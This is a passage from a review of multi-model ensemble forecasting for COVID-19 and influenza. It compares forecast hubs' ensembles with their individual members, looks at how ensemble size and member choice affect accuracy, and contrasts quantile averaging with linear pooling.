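Sherratt and colleagues also counted the countries in which the ensemble beat every member, including the one that proved best in hindsight. Two weeks ahead, it did so in 12 of the 32 countries for cases and in 26 for deaths. If an ensemble's rank among ten members were random, it would come first in about three countries. Over all four horizons, the ensemble beat every member in only three countries for cases and eight for deaths. Even so, it beat at least three-quarters of the members in 22 countries for cases and in 30 for deaths.

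The number of competitors also varied. Up to 15 models forecast cases in Germany but only six forecast deaths in Finland, and six models are easier to beat than 15. Sherratt and colleagues ran no statistical test of the differences, and they excluded forecasts made around any figure later revised by more than 5%. The results therefore describe weeks with fairly reliable data, while a real-time user would also have had some weeks with less reliable data.

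### Influenza

Before 2020, teams in CDC's FluSight challenge predicted the share of doctors' visits that were for influenza-like illness. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) cites two evaluations of seasonal influenza forecasts from those years and one of dengue forecasts. An ensemble performed best in all three. These diseases are easier to forecast than a new disease because they come back regularly and forecasters have years of data on them.

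After the pandemic, FluSight changed its target to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, which had little historical data. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored the first two seasons in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Both seasons were unusual, with influenza peaking late in 2021–22 and in early December in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second of 23 models in the first season and fifth of 18 in the second, counting the baseline and the ensemble. These ranks cover the whole season and all four horizons, so they compare the ensemble with the members that proved best in hindsight, which beat it in both seasons.

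| Forecasts | Other models scored | Median relative WIS | Best relative WIS | Ensemble's relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 to October 2021 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| US influenza admissions, February to June 2022 | 21 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| US influenza admissions, October 2022 to May 2023 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The ensemble's error was 11% higher than the best model's in 2021–22 and 26% higher in 2022–23. Its advantage over the typical model also shrank, from about 32% to 8%, partly because the members had improved. In the first season 5 members beat the baseline, compared with 11 in the second.

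As with COVID-19 deaths, the influenza ensemble was more consistent than its members. It ranked in the top half of forecasts 80% of the time in the first season and 79% in the second. Its relative WIS in individual states and territories was at most 1.08, while the worst result for a single model was 12.58. When Mathis and colleagues rescored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gives small states more influence, the same five models were at the top in both seasons, so the ensemble's second and fifth places weren't due to a few large states.

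There is less evidence for later seasons. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) covers the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. It mainly tests weighted ensembles, but it also compares FluSight's actual ensemble with the baseline. In the states and territories, the ensemble's WIS was 27%, 26% and 40% lower than the baseline's in the three successive seasons. Its 95% intervals contained 81%, 92% and 91% of outcomes. The comparison shows that the ensemble was useful, but not whether it beat any of its members.

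Results from Europe are more favourable. RespiCast, ECDC's hub, forecasts influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 the ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and most rounds of forecasting. The ensemble's intervals were somewhat too narrow. It did relatively worse in some weeks, and Gozzi and colleagues suggest several causes, including noisy or late data and a drop in the number of teams taking part, which could weaken the ensemble even if the remaining models were unchanged.

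### Germany and Poland, where single models won

The German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub had the strictest design. Its organisers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the first forecasts, and named the median ensemble as their main method, so they couldn't choose the most favourable method or score after seeing the results.

The first study period ran for ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020, when the second wave hit Germany and Poland and governments were changing both restrictions and testing rules. Thirteen teams took part. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues found that the ensemble did well but did not clearly beat the individual models. For German cases one week ahead, FIAS_FZJ-Epi1Ger had 29% less error than the ensemble (a mean WIS of 5,709 against 8,094). For Polish deaths, MOCOS-agent1, a model that simulates individual people, tied with the ensemble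 one week ahead and was slightly better two weeks ahead.

The second period covered twelve weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021, when restrictions were more stable. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, report that the ensemble was now consistently among the best methods and beat most members on every target. The clearest exception was Polish cases at longer horizons, where MOCOS-agent1 had 30% less error than the ensemble two weeks ahead.

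Over the two periods combined, the ensemble's forecasts of deaths clearly beat those of the individual models, except for deaths in Poland four weeks ahead. Its forecasts of cases were about as good as those of the best individual models one and two weeks ahead, but several members and the baseline beat it at three and four weeks.

### Why the ensembles failed on cases

CDC published ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases from August 2020 until December 2021. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from this period for the nation, the states and the counties. The ensemble was one of only two models that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory, and only one model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble overall. But the other models were generally weak, since only seven models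 beat the baseline at state level.

The ensemble's COVID-19 case forecasts were unreliable as waves grew, when people most needed them. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals for the states and territories contained fewer than half of the reported counts, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last set of forecasts CDC published, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon. An agency that judged the ensemble only by its rank among the models would have kept publishing it despite this poor coverage.

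Deaths were easier to forecast because most people who die of COVID-19 test positive first, so a rise in cases gives warning of a rise in deaths. Ordinary surveillance data contain no such early signal for cases. Reported deaths are also less erratic than reported cases, because the delay between infection and death varies from person to person, so the deaths from a spike in infections are spread over several weeks.

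Errors in case forecasts also grow quickly with the horizon. One person typically infects the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast spans more than four rounds of infection. Suppose cases are growing by 40% a week and a model assumes 20%. Its forecast will be 14% too low after one week and 46% too low after four. Averaging removes little of this error if most members estimate the growth rate from the same recent counts. In the European hub, the ensemble's median relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, but for deaths only from 0.69 to 0.76. In Germany and Poland, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 and 10 of 19 outcomes, respectively.

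### Turning points

Cramer and colleagues looked separately at four waves in which deaths changed quickly. In general, the models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the ensemble did the same. In Louisiana and Michigan, the ensemble's 95% intervals still contained at least 95% of outcomes, but only because they were very wide. Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern for cases. They sorted weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases according to how fast the virus was spreading. Most models did worst relative to the baseline while cases were rising, and next worst while they were falling. The models were most likely to forecast an increase at the peak, when cases were about to stop rising.

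The same thing happened with influenza. In 2022–23, admissions rose sharply through October and November to a peak of 26,600 in early December. In their worst weeks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. From October to January, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. That model relied on human judgement and didn't submit enough forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation.

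A median can also hide a peak that every member predicts. Suppose three models forecast the same three weeks, and each predicts 1,000 admissions in one week and 400 in the other two, but each puts the peak in a different week. Two of the three forecasts for any week are then 400, so the median is 400 throughout and shows no peak. The mean is 600 every week, so it shows no peak either. Mathis and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the timing of a peak is one reason why ensembles tend to forecast too little activity during steep rises and too much during steep falls.

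In other cases a few members forecast the change, but the ensemble missed it because most members did. Polish cases peaked around the start of April 2021. Two models from Polish teams, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, forecast the downturn, while most other models and the ensemble forecast a continued rise. The two teams later said they had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March. An ensemble that treats all members alike can't use this kind of information unless about half of its members include it.

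Cases in Germany began to rise again in late February 2021 because the more contagious Alpha variant was replacing the older virus, but teams had little data on its spread. Only two of the teams forecasting German cases built the variant into their models, and they did so on 1 March, after the rise had begun. When the Karlen-pypm team made the change, its forecasts went from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic.

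One German model, ITWW-county_repro, did forecast the rise on 15 February, two weeks earlier. It extends recent trends in each county and adds up the results, so it may have detected growth that had already begun in a few states. But earlier in the decline it had also forecast upturns that did not happen. Judging models only at turning points is risky because it doesn't count such false alarms, and a model that predicted a reversal every week would be right about every reversal. Cramer and colleagues make the same objection.

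### Whether a small edge over the best member matters

For US deaths, the ensemble's error was only 3% lower than the best member's, which may seem a small gain for the work of running a hub. If CDC had known in spring 2020 that UMass-MechBayes would be the most accurate member, it could have published that model alone with almost no loss of accuracy.

The usual reply is that nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. The German and Polish results allow a rough test because the same hub scored two periods only weeks apart. A health agency could have used the autumn 2020 scores to choose the member with the lowest WIS for each target, then relied on it in early 2021. The table uses one-week-ahead forecasts and includes only models with enough forecasts to get a score.

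| Target | Best member in autumn 2020 | Its WIS, autumn | Ensemble's WIS, autumn | Its WIS, early 2021 | Ensemble's WIS, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | FIAS_FZJ-Epi1Ger | 5,709 | 8,094 | 6,294 | 4,660 |
| Deaths, Germany | EpiNow2 | 120 | 135 | 188 | 150 |
| Cases, Poland | EpiNow2 | 7,041 | 8,862 | 5,906 | 4,403 |
| Deaths, Poland | MOCOS-agent1 | 147 | 148 | 132 | 103 |

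All four members beat the ensemble in autumn, though for Polish deaths the difference was negligible. In early 2021, all four had 25% to 35% more error than the ensemble. On three of the four targets, another model beat the ensemble in early 2021 by less than 10%, but an agency choosing by autumn scores wouldn't have picked any of them. One joined the hub only in January, one had submitted too few autumn forecasts to be scored, and one had been far behind the ensemble. The samples are small, with ten and twelve forecasts per target, and the four targets aren't independent of one another. Some teams also changed their models between the periods, although an agency would face that problem too.

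The influenza results show the opposite. CMU-TimeSeries was the best model in 2021–22, and its error in 2022–23 was 13% lower than the ensemble's. It was the only model to beat the ensemble in both seasons. However, the best model of 2022–23, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had been slightly worse than the baseline the season before. A model can keep its lead over the ensemble from one season to the next, but two seasons are too few to tell whether that lead will last or was due to luck.

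An agency that relies on one model also risks losing it. LNQ-ens1, the only model that beat the US ensemble for cases overall, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. An agency using it would have had to find a replacement just as cases began to rise. Its good interval coverage is also partly due to having made no forecasts for the Delta and Omicron waves, when other models' intervals did very badly.

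Choosing the wrong model increased error much more than choosing the right one reduced it. In the US evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts, using UMass-MechBayes instead of the ensemble would have increased error by 3%, and using the median model would have increased it by about 45%. Nine of the 26 models did no better than the baseline.

A model's fame would also have been a poor guide to its quality. Colonna and colleagues searched news, research and policy databases for mentions of the models they tested. The model mentioned most often in the media had some of the most accurate central forecasts, but it ranked in the bottom third for its probabilistic forecasts because its intervals were far too narrow. A hospital that relied on those intervals to plan its reserve beds would have kept too few.

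## How many members an ensemble needs, and which kinds add most

An agency publishing an ensemble must decide how many teams to recruit, and each extra model takes money and time. The number varied widely during the pandemic. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that 67 teams contributed forecasts to the US hub and 48 to the European hub, both of which were open to anyone. Australia's government contracted a few institutes, and its ensemble averaged 3.03 members.

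### Accuracy and size

Researchers can estimate what each extra member adds by recombining old hub submissions into new ensembles and scoring them. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, did this for five US forecasting efforts: influenza-like illness, influenza admissions, and COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths. They kept the models that had submitted at least 90% of the possible forecasts and combined them into ensembles of every size. According to the paper's appendix, every combination of the eight influenza admissions models gave 255 ensembles, and every combination of the eleven COVID-19 admissions models gave 2,047. The 23 models of influenza-like illness would have given more than eight million, so Fox and colleagues took a random sample of up to 1,000 of each size.

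Every ensemble with more than three members beat the baseline, but accuracy improved slowly with additional members. For influenza admissions, going from four members to seven improved the average score by only 2%. However, the interquartile range of scores, which covers the middle half of the ensembles, shrank by 56.5%. The risk of choosing a poor combination of members is therefore greater with four members than with seven.

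Part of this narrowing occurs because larger ensembles drawn from the same candidates share more members. With eight candidates, any two ensembles of seven share at least six members, so their scores can't differ much, whereas two ensembles of four may share none. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, pointed out the same problem in a similar experiment on the European hub's forecasts for five countries, but they still found narrowing at small sizes, where some ensembles had no members in common.

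The European curves had much the same shape as the American ones. Accuracy usually improved most between two and four members, then levelled off or improved more slowly, though for deaths in Poland it kept improving moderately at larger sizes. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the baseline. Becker and colleagues recommend about four to six members.

Strongly correlated errors would produce a curve like this. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, roughly the figure for US COVID-19 cases, the formula for the error of an average gives a typical error 16% below a single member's with four members and 19% below with seven. Going from four members to seven therefore reduces the error by about 3%, close to the 2% that Fox and colleagues found.

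### Choosing members by their past scores

If four members are nearly enough, a hub could try to pick the best four. Fox and colleagues compared two ways to do this, using an earlier training period to choose the members and a later test period to score them. One method took the four models with the best individual scores. The other scored every possible group of four as an ensemble and took the best group. An earlier version of the study, *Optimizing the number of models included in outbreak forecasting ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024), compares these ensembles with the one each hub published. A score below 1 means the ensemble did better than the published one.

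| Forecasts | Average size of published ensemble | All groups of four, mean (range) | Four best individual models | Best group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 15 | 1.01 (0.81–1.20) | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| COVID-19 admissions | 17 | 1.08 (0.94–1.27) | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 19 | 1.14 (1.02–1.37) | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Influenza-like illness | 23 | 1.13 (0.89–1.90) | 1.08 | 0.94 |
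| Influenza admissions | 21 | 0.99 (0.79–1.23) | 0.94 | 0.84 |

An ensemble of the four best individual models did worse than the published ensemble on four of the five targets, and on COVID-19 cases it did worse than the average four-model ensemble. Across all ensemble sizes, picking the best individual models for cases matched or beat a random choice only 33% of the time. The training period for cases ended in early November 2021, just before the Omicron wave, so the models that had done best until then may have been poorly suited to forecasting it.

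Choosing members as a group worked better than choosing them individually. It beat the published ensemble on four targets, and across all sizes and hubs it did as well as or better than a random choice 88% of the time, compared with 63% for individual selection. A group can score well because its members offset one another's errors, which individual scores don't measure. But each target had only one training period and one test period, and the final article claims only that the best group of four performed similarly to the published ensemble. For COVID-19 deaths, no group of four matched the published ensemble of about 19 members, so a larger ensemble was still worth having there.

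Becker and colleagues tried a method closer to what a hub might do every week. On each forecast date they combined only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. Averaged over the five countries, these ensembles did about as well as one using every model, and for deaths they were more often worse than better. Some small ensembles beat the full one in hindsight, but selecting by recent scores didn't find them. Four weeks of forecasts may be too few to separate skill from luck, and Becker and colleagues selected individual models rather than groups, so their result doesn't contradict the American one.

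### Measuring what one member adds

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposes two ways for a hub to measure how much a member contributes to an ensemble. In the simpler one, leave-one-model-out, the hub scores the full ensemble on a forecast target, then rebuilds it without the member and scores it again. The increase in error is the member's importance for that target, and it is negative if the ensemble was better without the member. The hub then averages the member's importance over all targets.

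The result depends on which other models happen to be in the ensemble. The second measure reduces this dependence by adding the member to every possible group of the others. It adapts the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. For each group size, the hub calculates the average improvement from adding the member to a group of that size, then averages over the sizes:

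$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\left(\text{average gain from adding member } i \text{ to } s \text{ others}\right)$$

The original Shapley value also counts what a player adds to an empty team. Kim and colleagues leave that out because an empty ensemble has no forecast to score.

In the earlier example, three teams forecast 900, 1,000 and 1,400 deaths when 1,200 people died, so their average missed by 100. Without the 1,400 forecast, the average would be 950 and the error 250, so that team's leave-one-out importance is 250 − 100 = 150.

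| Forecast | Its own error | Leave-one-out importance | Shapley-type importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300 | −100 | −25 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −50 | 37.5 |
| 1,400 | 200 | 150 | 187.5 |

The teams that forecast 1,000 and 1,400 were equally accurate, but the 1,000 forecast made the ensemble worse and the 1,400 forecast made it much better, because it was the only one that was too high. Dropping either of the two low forecasts would improve the ensemble, but dropping both would leave only the 1,400 forecast and double the error from 100 to 200. A hub therefore can't just remove every member with a negative leave-one-out score.

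For a plain average, it is possible to work out exactly when a member helps on a given target. Suppose an ensemble has $n$ members and the other $n-1$ are too low by an average of $m$. If the remaining member is too low by $e$, with $e$ negative when it is too high, including it reduces the ensemble's error when

$$-(2n-1)\,m<e<m$$

To improve an ensemble's forecast, a member that errs in the same direction as the others has to be more accurate than their average, but one that errs in the opposite direction can help even if it is very inaccurate. In an ensemble of nine whose other members are 10 deaths too low on average, a model that is up to 170 deaths too high would improve the forecast. Such an inaccurate model still isn't a good member, because on other targets it will err in the same direction as the rest. Kim and colleagues show that, over many targets, a model's expected importance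 is higher when its own errors are small, when they offset the other members' errors, and when the others' errors are similar to one another.

Similar reasoning applies to the width of forecasts. In one of their simulations, three forecasters had the right central value, but two of their distributions were too narrow, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 when the true figure was 1. The third forecaster was the most important member when its standard deviation was between 0.7 and about 2.4. A forecaster that greatly overstated the uncertainty was therefore more useful than one that stated it correctly, because it offset the overconfidence of the other two.

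### Ten models of COVID-19 deaths

Kim and colleagues then applied both measures to ten models that had submitted over 90% of the possible forecasts of US deaths from November 2020 to November 2022. They averaged the models' forecasts at each quantile and scored them with WIS.

| Model | Average WIS | Shapley-type importance | Leave-one-out importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
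| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

More accurate models were generally more important, but the two rankings differed in several places. BPagano-RtDriven was the most accurate model, but Karlen-pypm was the most important, even though it had missed about 6% of the forecasts and Kim and colleagues gave it the worst available score for each missed forecast. USC-SI_kJalpha was barely better than the baseline on its own but improved the ensemble, while the more accurate MOBS-GLEAM_COVID made the ensemble slightly worse.

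Half of the ten models had a negative leave-one-out importance, but only two had a negative Shapley-type importance. The Shapley-type measure also counts what a model adds to smaller ensembles, and it is easier to improve an ensemble of two or three models than one of nine. The effects were small. Including PSI-DRAFT, by far the worst model, worsened the WIS of the ten-model average by only 1.00, when the models' own scores ranged from 40 to 72.

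These figures depend on how the hub combines forecasts. Kim and colleagues used a mean, and a median responds differently because it ignores how far away an extreme forecast is. The computation for the Shapley-type measure also grows quickly, from 1,023 ensembles per target with ten models to more than a billion with thirty. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) have since released *modelimportance*, software that calculates both measures from files in the hubverse format, so hub organisers can run them on their own archives.

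The UK Health Security Agency compared the ensembles it issued in the winter of 2024–25 with other combinations of the same models. According to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the agency's forecasts often performed about as well as the optimal ensembles.

### Massachusetts, December 2021

On 27 November 2021, teams forecast how many people would die of COVID-19 in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December. Kim and colleagues examined nine models that had forecast every week of that year. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the least accurate of the nine, with a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. It was also the most important member of the ensemble, because the other eight forecasts were too low and its own was much too high, so including it moved the average towards the actual number. When Kim and colleagues removed each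 model in turn, only the ensemble without CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had a central forecast below 150 deaths.

This example covers one week in one state, and an agency couldn't have known in November that the other models' forecasts would be too low. If deaths had fallen, the same forecast would have been the most harmful in the ensemble. Over the whole year in Massachusetts, more accurate models were on average more important. The example is a reason not to delete a forecast just because it is far from the others, but it doesn't justify adding inaccurate models.

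### Whether the type of model matters

Hub organisers often try to recruit different types of model. Mechanistic models represent how a disease passes from person to person. Statistical models extend patterns in the data without representing transmission, and semi-mechanistic models combine the two approaches. A hub could favour one type if it were clearly more accurate.

Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, looked for such a difference in 181,851 forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, which 47 models had submitted to the European hub over two years. Simple averages differed between types, but models forecast different countries in different weeks, so a type that covered quieter periods would look better than it was. Sherratt, Grah and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the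 country, the state of the epidemic, how far ahead the forecast was and differences between individual models, and found little systematic difference between the types.

Models that forecast only one country did slightly better than those that covered several, though the evidence was weak. Local knowledge could explain the difference, as with the Polish teams that anticipated tighter restrictions in spring 2021. Differences between individual models remained large, and with 47 models split among five types, the study could have missed a modest advantage for one type. *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an earlier analysis of death forecasts by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, found that mechanistic models varied most, from better than the ensemble to three times worse.

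Becker and colleagues found that ensembles mixing model types performed similarly to ensembles of a single type, especially once they had more than two members. They were testing whether a mixture could help even if no type is better than another, since different methods might make different errors. They also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were, and found no clear relationship between that distance and the ensemble's accuracy.

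This doesn't contradict the identity for the error of an average, since a group may disagree widely only because some of its members are bad. Grimbeck (2026) combined 15 models on simulated epidemics in a master's thesis, *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, and concluded that an ensemble needs both skill and diversity because neither can substitute for the other. The European test also had few single-type ensembles, and its pool contained no near-copies or clearly poor models, so it can't rule out that diversity would matter more in a pool that had them.

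### People as members

Human forecasters are a more unusual kind of member because they can use information that is hard to put into a model, such as an announcement of new restrictions. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) recruited 32 people, about half of them self-described experts, to forecast through a web application between October 2020 and March 2021. Each participant set the centre and width of a distribution on a chart. The researchers averaged the participants' quantiles and compared the result with a median ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish hub, which had about five members.

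The crowd's forecasts two weeks ahead had 11% less error than the ensemble's for cases but 26% more for deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are good at foreseeing changes that are hard to model, but have trouble estimating how many deaths will follow from a given number of cases. The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases two weeks ahead contained only 55% of outcomes.

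The official hub ensemble included the crowd forecast and a simple model by the same researchers. Together they reduced the ensemble's error on cases by 10% two weeks ahead. On deaths, they reduced the error only one week ahead and increased it by 5% four weeks ahead. However, the typical crowd forecast came from only six people, most participants dropped out after one submission, and the only two who forecast every week were researchers on the study.

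*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial with a less clear result. The trial attracted 90 participants over 13 weeks in summer 2021. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd had 5% more error than the European hub's ensemble on the ordinary scale but 9% less on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors in proportion to the number of cases. The hub's forecasts were generally lower than the crowd's, so its errors were smaller when cases fell suddenly in July but larger while cases were still rising. The crowd was also a member of the hub's ensemble, so the two weren't entirely separate.

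In the same trial, an ensemble of experts and non-experts did better than an ensemble of either group alone. The combined group was also larger, which may explain part of the gain.

People have also forecast other outbreaks well. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) found that combined human forecasts often beat computational models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that experts and models performed about equally well, although experts were somewhat too likely to predict that a few cases would persist. Human forecasters can also start early. *Chimeric forecasting* reports that experts were already forecasting COVID-19 in February 2020, two months before the US hub opened.

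### Separate teams with the same data

Hubs usually treat each submission as separate, but the number of submissions can overstate the number of distinct approaches. Fox and colleagues combined 23 models of influenza-like illness that came under only eight or nine team names. Six of the models came from pairing two transmission models with three methods of fitting them to data.

Separate teams don't guarantee separate errors either, since most COVID-19 teams used the same reported counts. One team can also supply members that differ in useful ways. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists three leading members of CDC's current COVID-19 hub, two of them from the University of Massachusetts. One of those two extends each state's recent values, and the other is a machine-learning model built from decision trees.

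The researchers who ran the crowd forecast also submitted two models from the same software package to the German and Polish hub. The renewal model forecast deaths by extending the trend in deaths, while the convolution model calculated future deaths from reported cases and the delay between a case and a death. The hub never included the convolution model in its official ensemble because it seemed too similar to the renewal model.

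That was probably a mistake. When Bosse and colleagues (2022) later recalculated the ensemble's forecasts of deaths, adding the renewal model or the crowd forecast alone mostly made them worse. Adding the convolution model alone improved them at every horizon, although that model had 22% more error than the ensemble two weeks ahead. The renewal and convolution models shared authors and software but not their main source of information. The benefit depended on the hub's use of a median. Adding the convolution model to an ensemble that averaged quantiles mostly made the forecasts slightly worse, perhaps because it shifted them in the right direction but too far.

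A team's name and the type of its model are therefore weak evidence of independence. The data a model uses and whether it accounts for new restrictions may be better evidence. Becker and colleagues suggest classifying models by these features or by the pattern of their past errors.

### Correcting a shared error instead of adding members

Adding members can't remove an error that all of them make, but a hub can sometimes correct it directly. Models that extend recent growth tend to overshoot when an epidemic peaks, because they don't allow for the shrinking number of people left to infect. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, developed a correction for this that they call epimodulation. It multiplies each forecast by a factor that falls as the forecast epidemic grows:

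$$\tilde y_t=\hat y_t\,e^{-\theta\,(\hat y_1+\dots+\hat y_t)}$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the original forecast for week $t$ and $\theta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model forecasts 100, 140, 196 and 274 admissions over the next four weeks, which is growth of 40% a week. With $\theta$ at 0.0005, the corrected forecasts are 95, 124, 158 and 192, and weekly growth slows from 31% to 22%. Gibson and colleagues choose the $\theta$ that would have made past forecasts most accurate. Before the first wave begins to slow, $\theta$ is zero, so the forecasts don't change.

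The method reduced the average error of three simple statistical models by about 10% for COVID-19 admissions and 20% for influenza admissions, and by more around peaks. When applied to the US COVID-19 hub's own ensemble from June 2021 to May 2023, it reduced error by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% in the periods before and during peaks.

That is more than the hub could have expected from recruiting more models of the same kind. Its ensemble for COVID-19 admissions averaged 17 members in the period Fox and colleagues tested. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of extra members would reduce the typical error by only about 2%. This comparison is approximate because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases, not admissions. Recruiting would probably help more in a hub with only two or three members. Adding the crowd and one model to the German and Polish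 ensemble reduced its error on cases by 10% two weeks ahead, about double the average gain from epimodulation in the US hub.

Epimodulation's factor is never above 1, so it can lower a forecast that overshoots a peak but can't raise one that is too low during a steep rise, when hub ensembles have also failed. It needs data from earlier waves, which a new disease doesn't provide. Gibson and colleagues say the gains came without a loss for any region, period or horizon, but one of their three statistical models became 2% less accurate one week ahead for COVID-19, and about 6% of regions saw no improvement from it. The gains for COVID-19 also shrank over the three years of the test. All of these results are retrospective, and Gibson and colleagues advise hubs to test the method on their own past forecasts before using it in an outbreak.

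## Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

A hub has to combine its members' predictive distributions into one. It can average the members' values at each quantile level, which is quantile averaging, or average the probabilities they assign to each value, which is the linear pool. Both rules produce the same mean, but the linear pool is wider when the members disagree. Much of the difference is in the tails, so the choice matters most to a hospital that needs to know how likely it is to run out of beds.

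### The two rules on one example

Suppose two members forecast next week's hospital admissions with normal distributions. One has a mean of 90 and the other a mean of 110, and both have a standard deviation of 10.

To average quantiles, the hub takes the mean of the members' values at each quantile level. At the 0.975 level the members' values are 109.6 and 129.6, so the ensemble's value is 119.6. At the 0.025 level they are 70.4 and 90.4, which gives 80.4. The resulting ensemble is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. It is exactly as wide as each member, and would be even if the members' means were much further apart.

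To form the linear pool, the hub averages the members' probabilities for one number of admissions at a time. The first member gives a 99.9% chance that admissions will be 120 or fewer, and the second gives 84.1%, so the pool gives 92.0%. The hub repeats this for other numbers until it finds the numbers at which the pooled probability reaches 2.5% and 97.5%.

| | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
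| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 14.1 |
| 95% interval | 80.4 to 119.6 | 73.5 to 126.5 |
| Chance of more than 120 admissions | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Chance of more than 130 admissions | 0.13% | 1.1% |

For a hospital with room for 130 admissions, the estimated risk of exceeding capacity is about eight times higher under the linear pool than under quantile averaging, although both methods combine the same two forecasts.

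Which rule is easier to apply depends on the format of the submitted forecasts. According to *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023), CDC's early influenza challenges asked for a probability for each range of values, which a hub can pool directly. Hubs that collect quantiles can average them directly, but for a linear pool they must first estimate each member's full distribution from its 23 quantiles. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this and then draws 10,000 values from each member's distribution. The hub has to assume a shape for the tails beyond the outermost quantiles, but in the paper's test on influenza forecasts, two different shapes gave almost identical scores.

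### Why the linear pool is wider

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the quantile average always has a lower variance than the linear pool. Imagining random draws from each ensemble makes the reason clear. To draw from the linear pool, pick a member at random and draw from its distribution. The results vary because each member's distribution has some width, and also because the members have different means. With means $\mu_i$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and an ensemble mean of $\bar\mu$, the pool's variance is

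$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

To draw from the quantile average, pick one quantile level at random and average all the members' values at that level. Every draw uses every member, so the differences between their means add nothing to the variation. The standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the standard deviations, so

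$$\sigma_{\text{quantile}}\le\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i$$

The two sides are equal when the members' distributions have the same shape. In the example, the pool has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, and the quantile average has a variance of 100.

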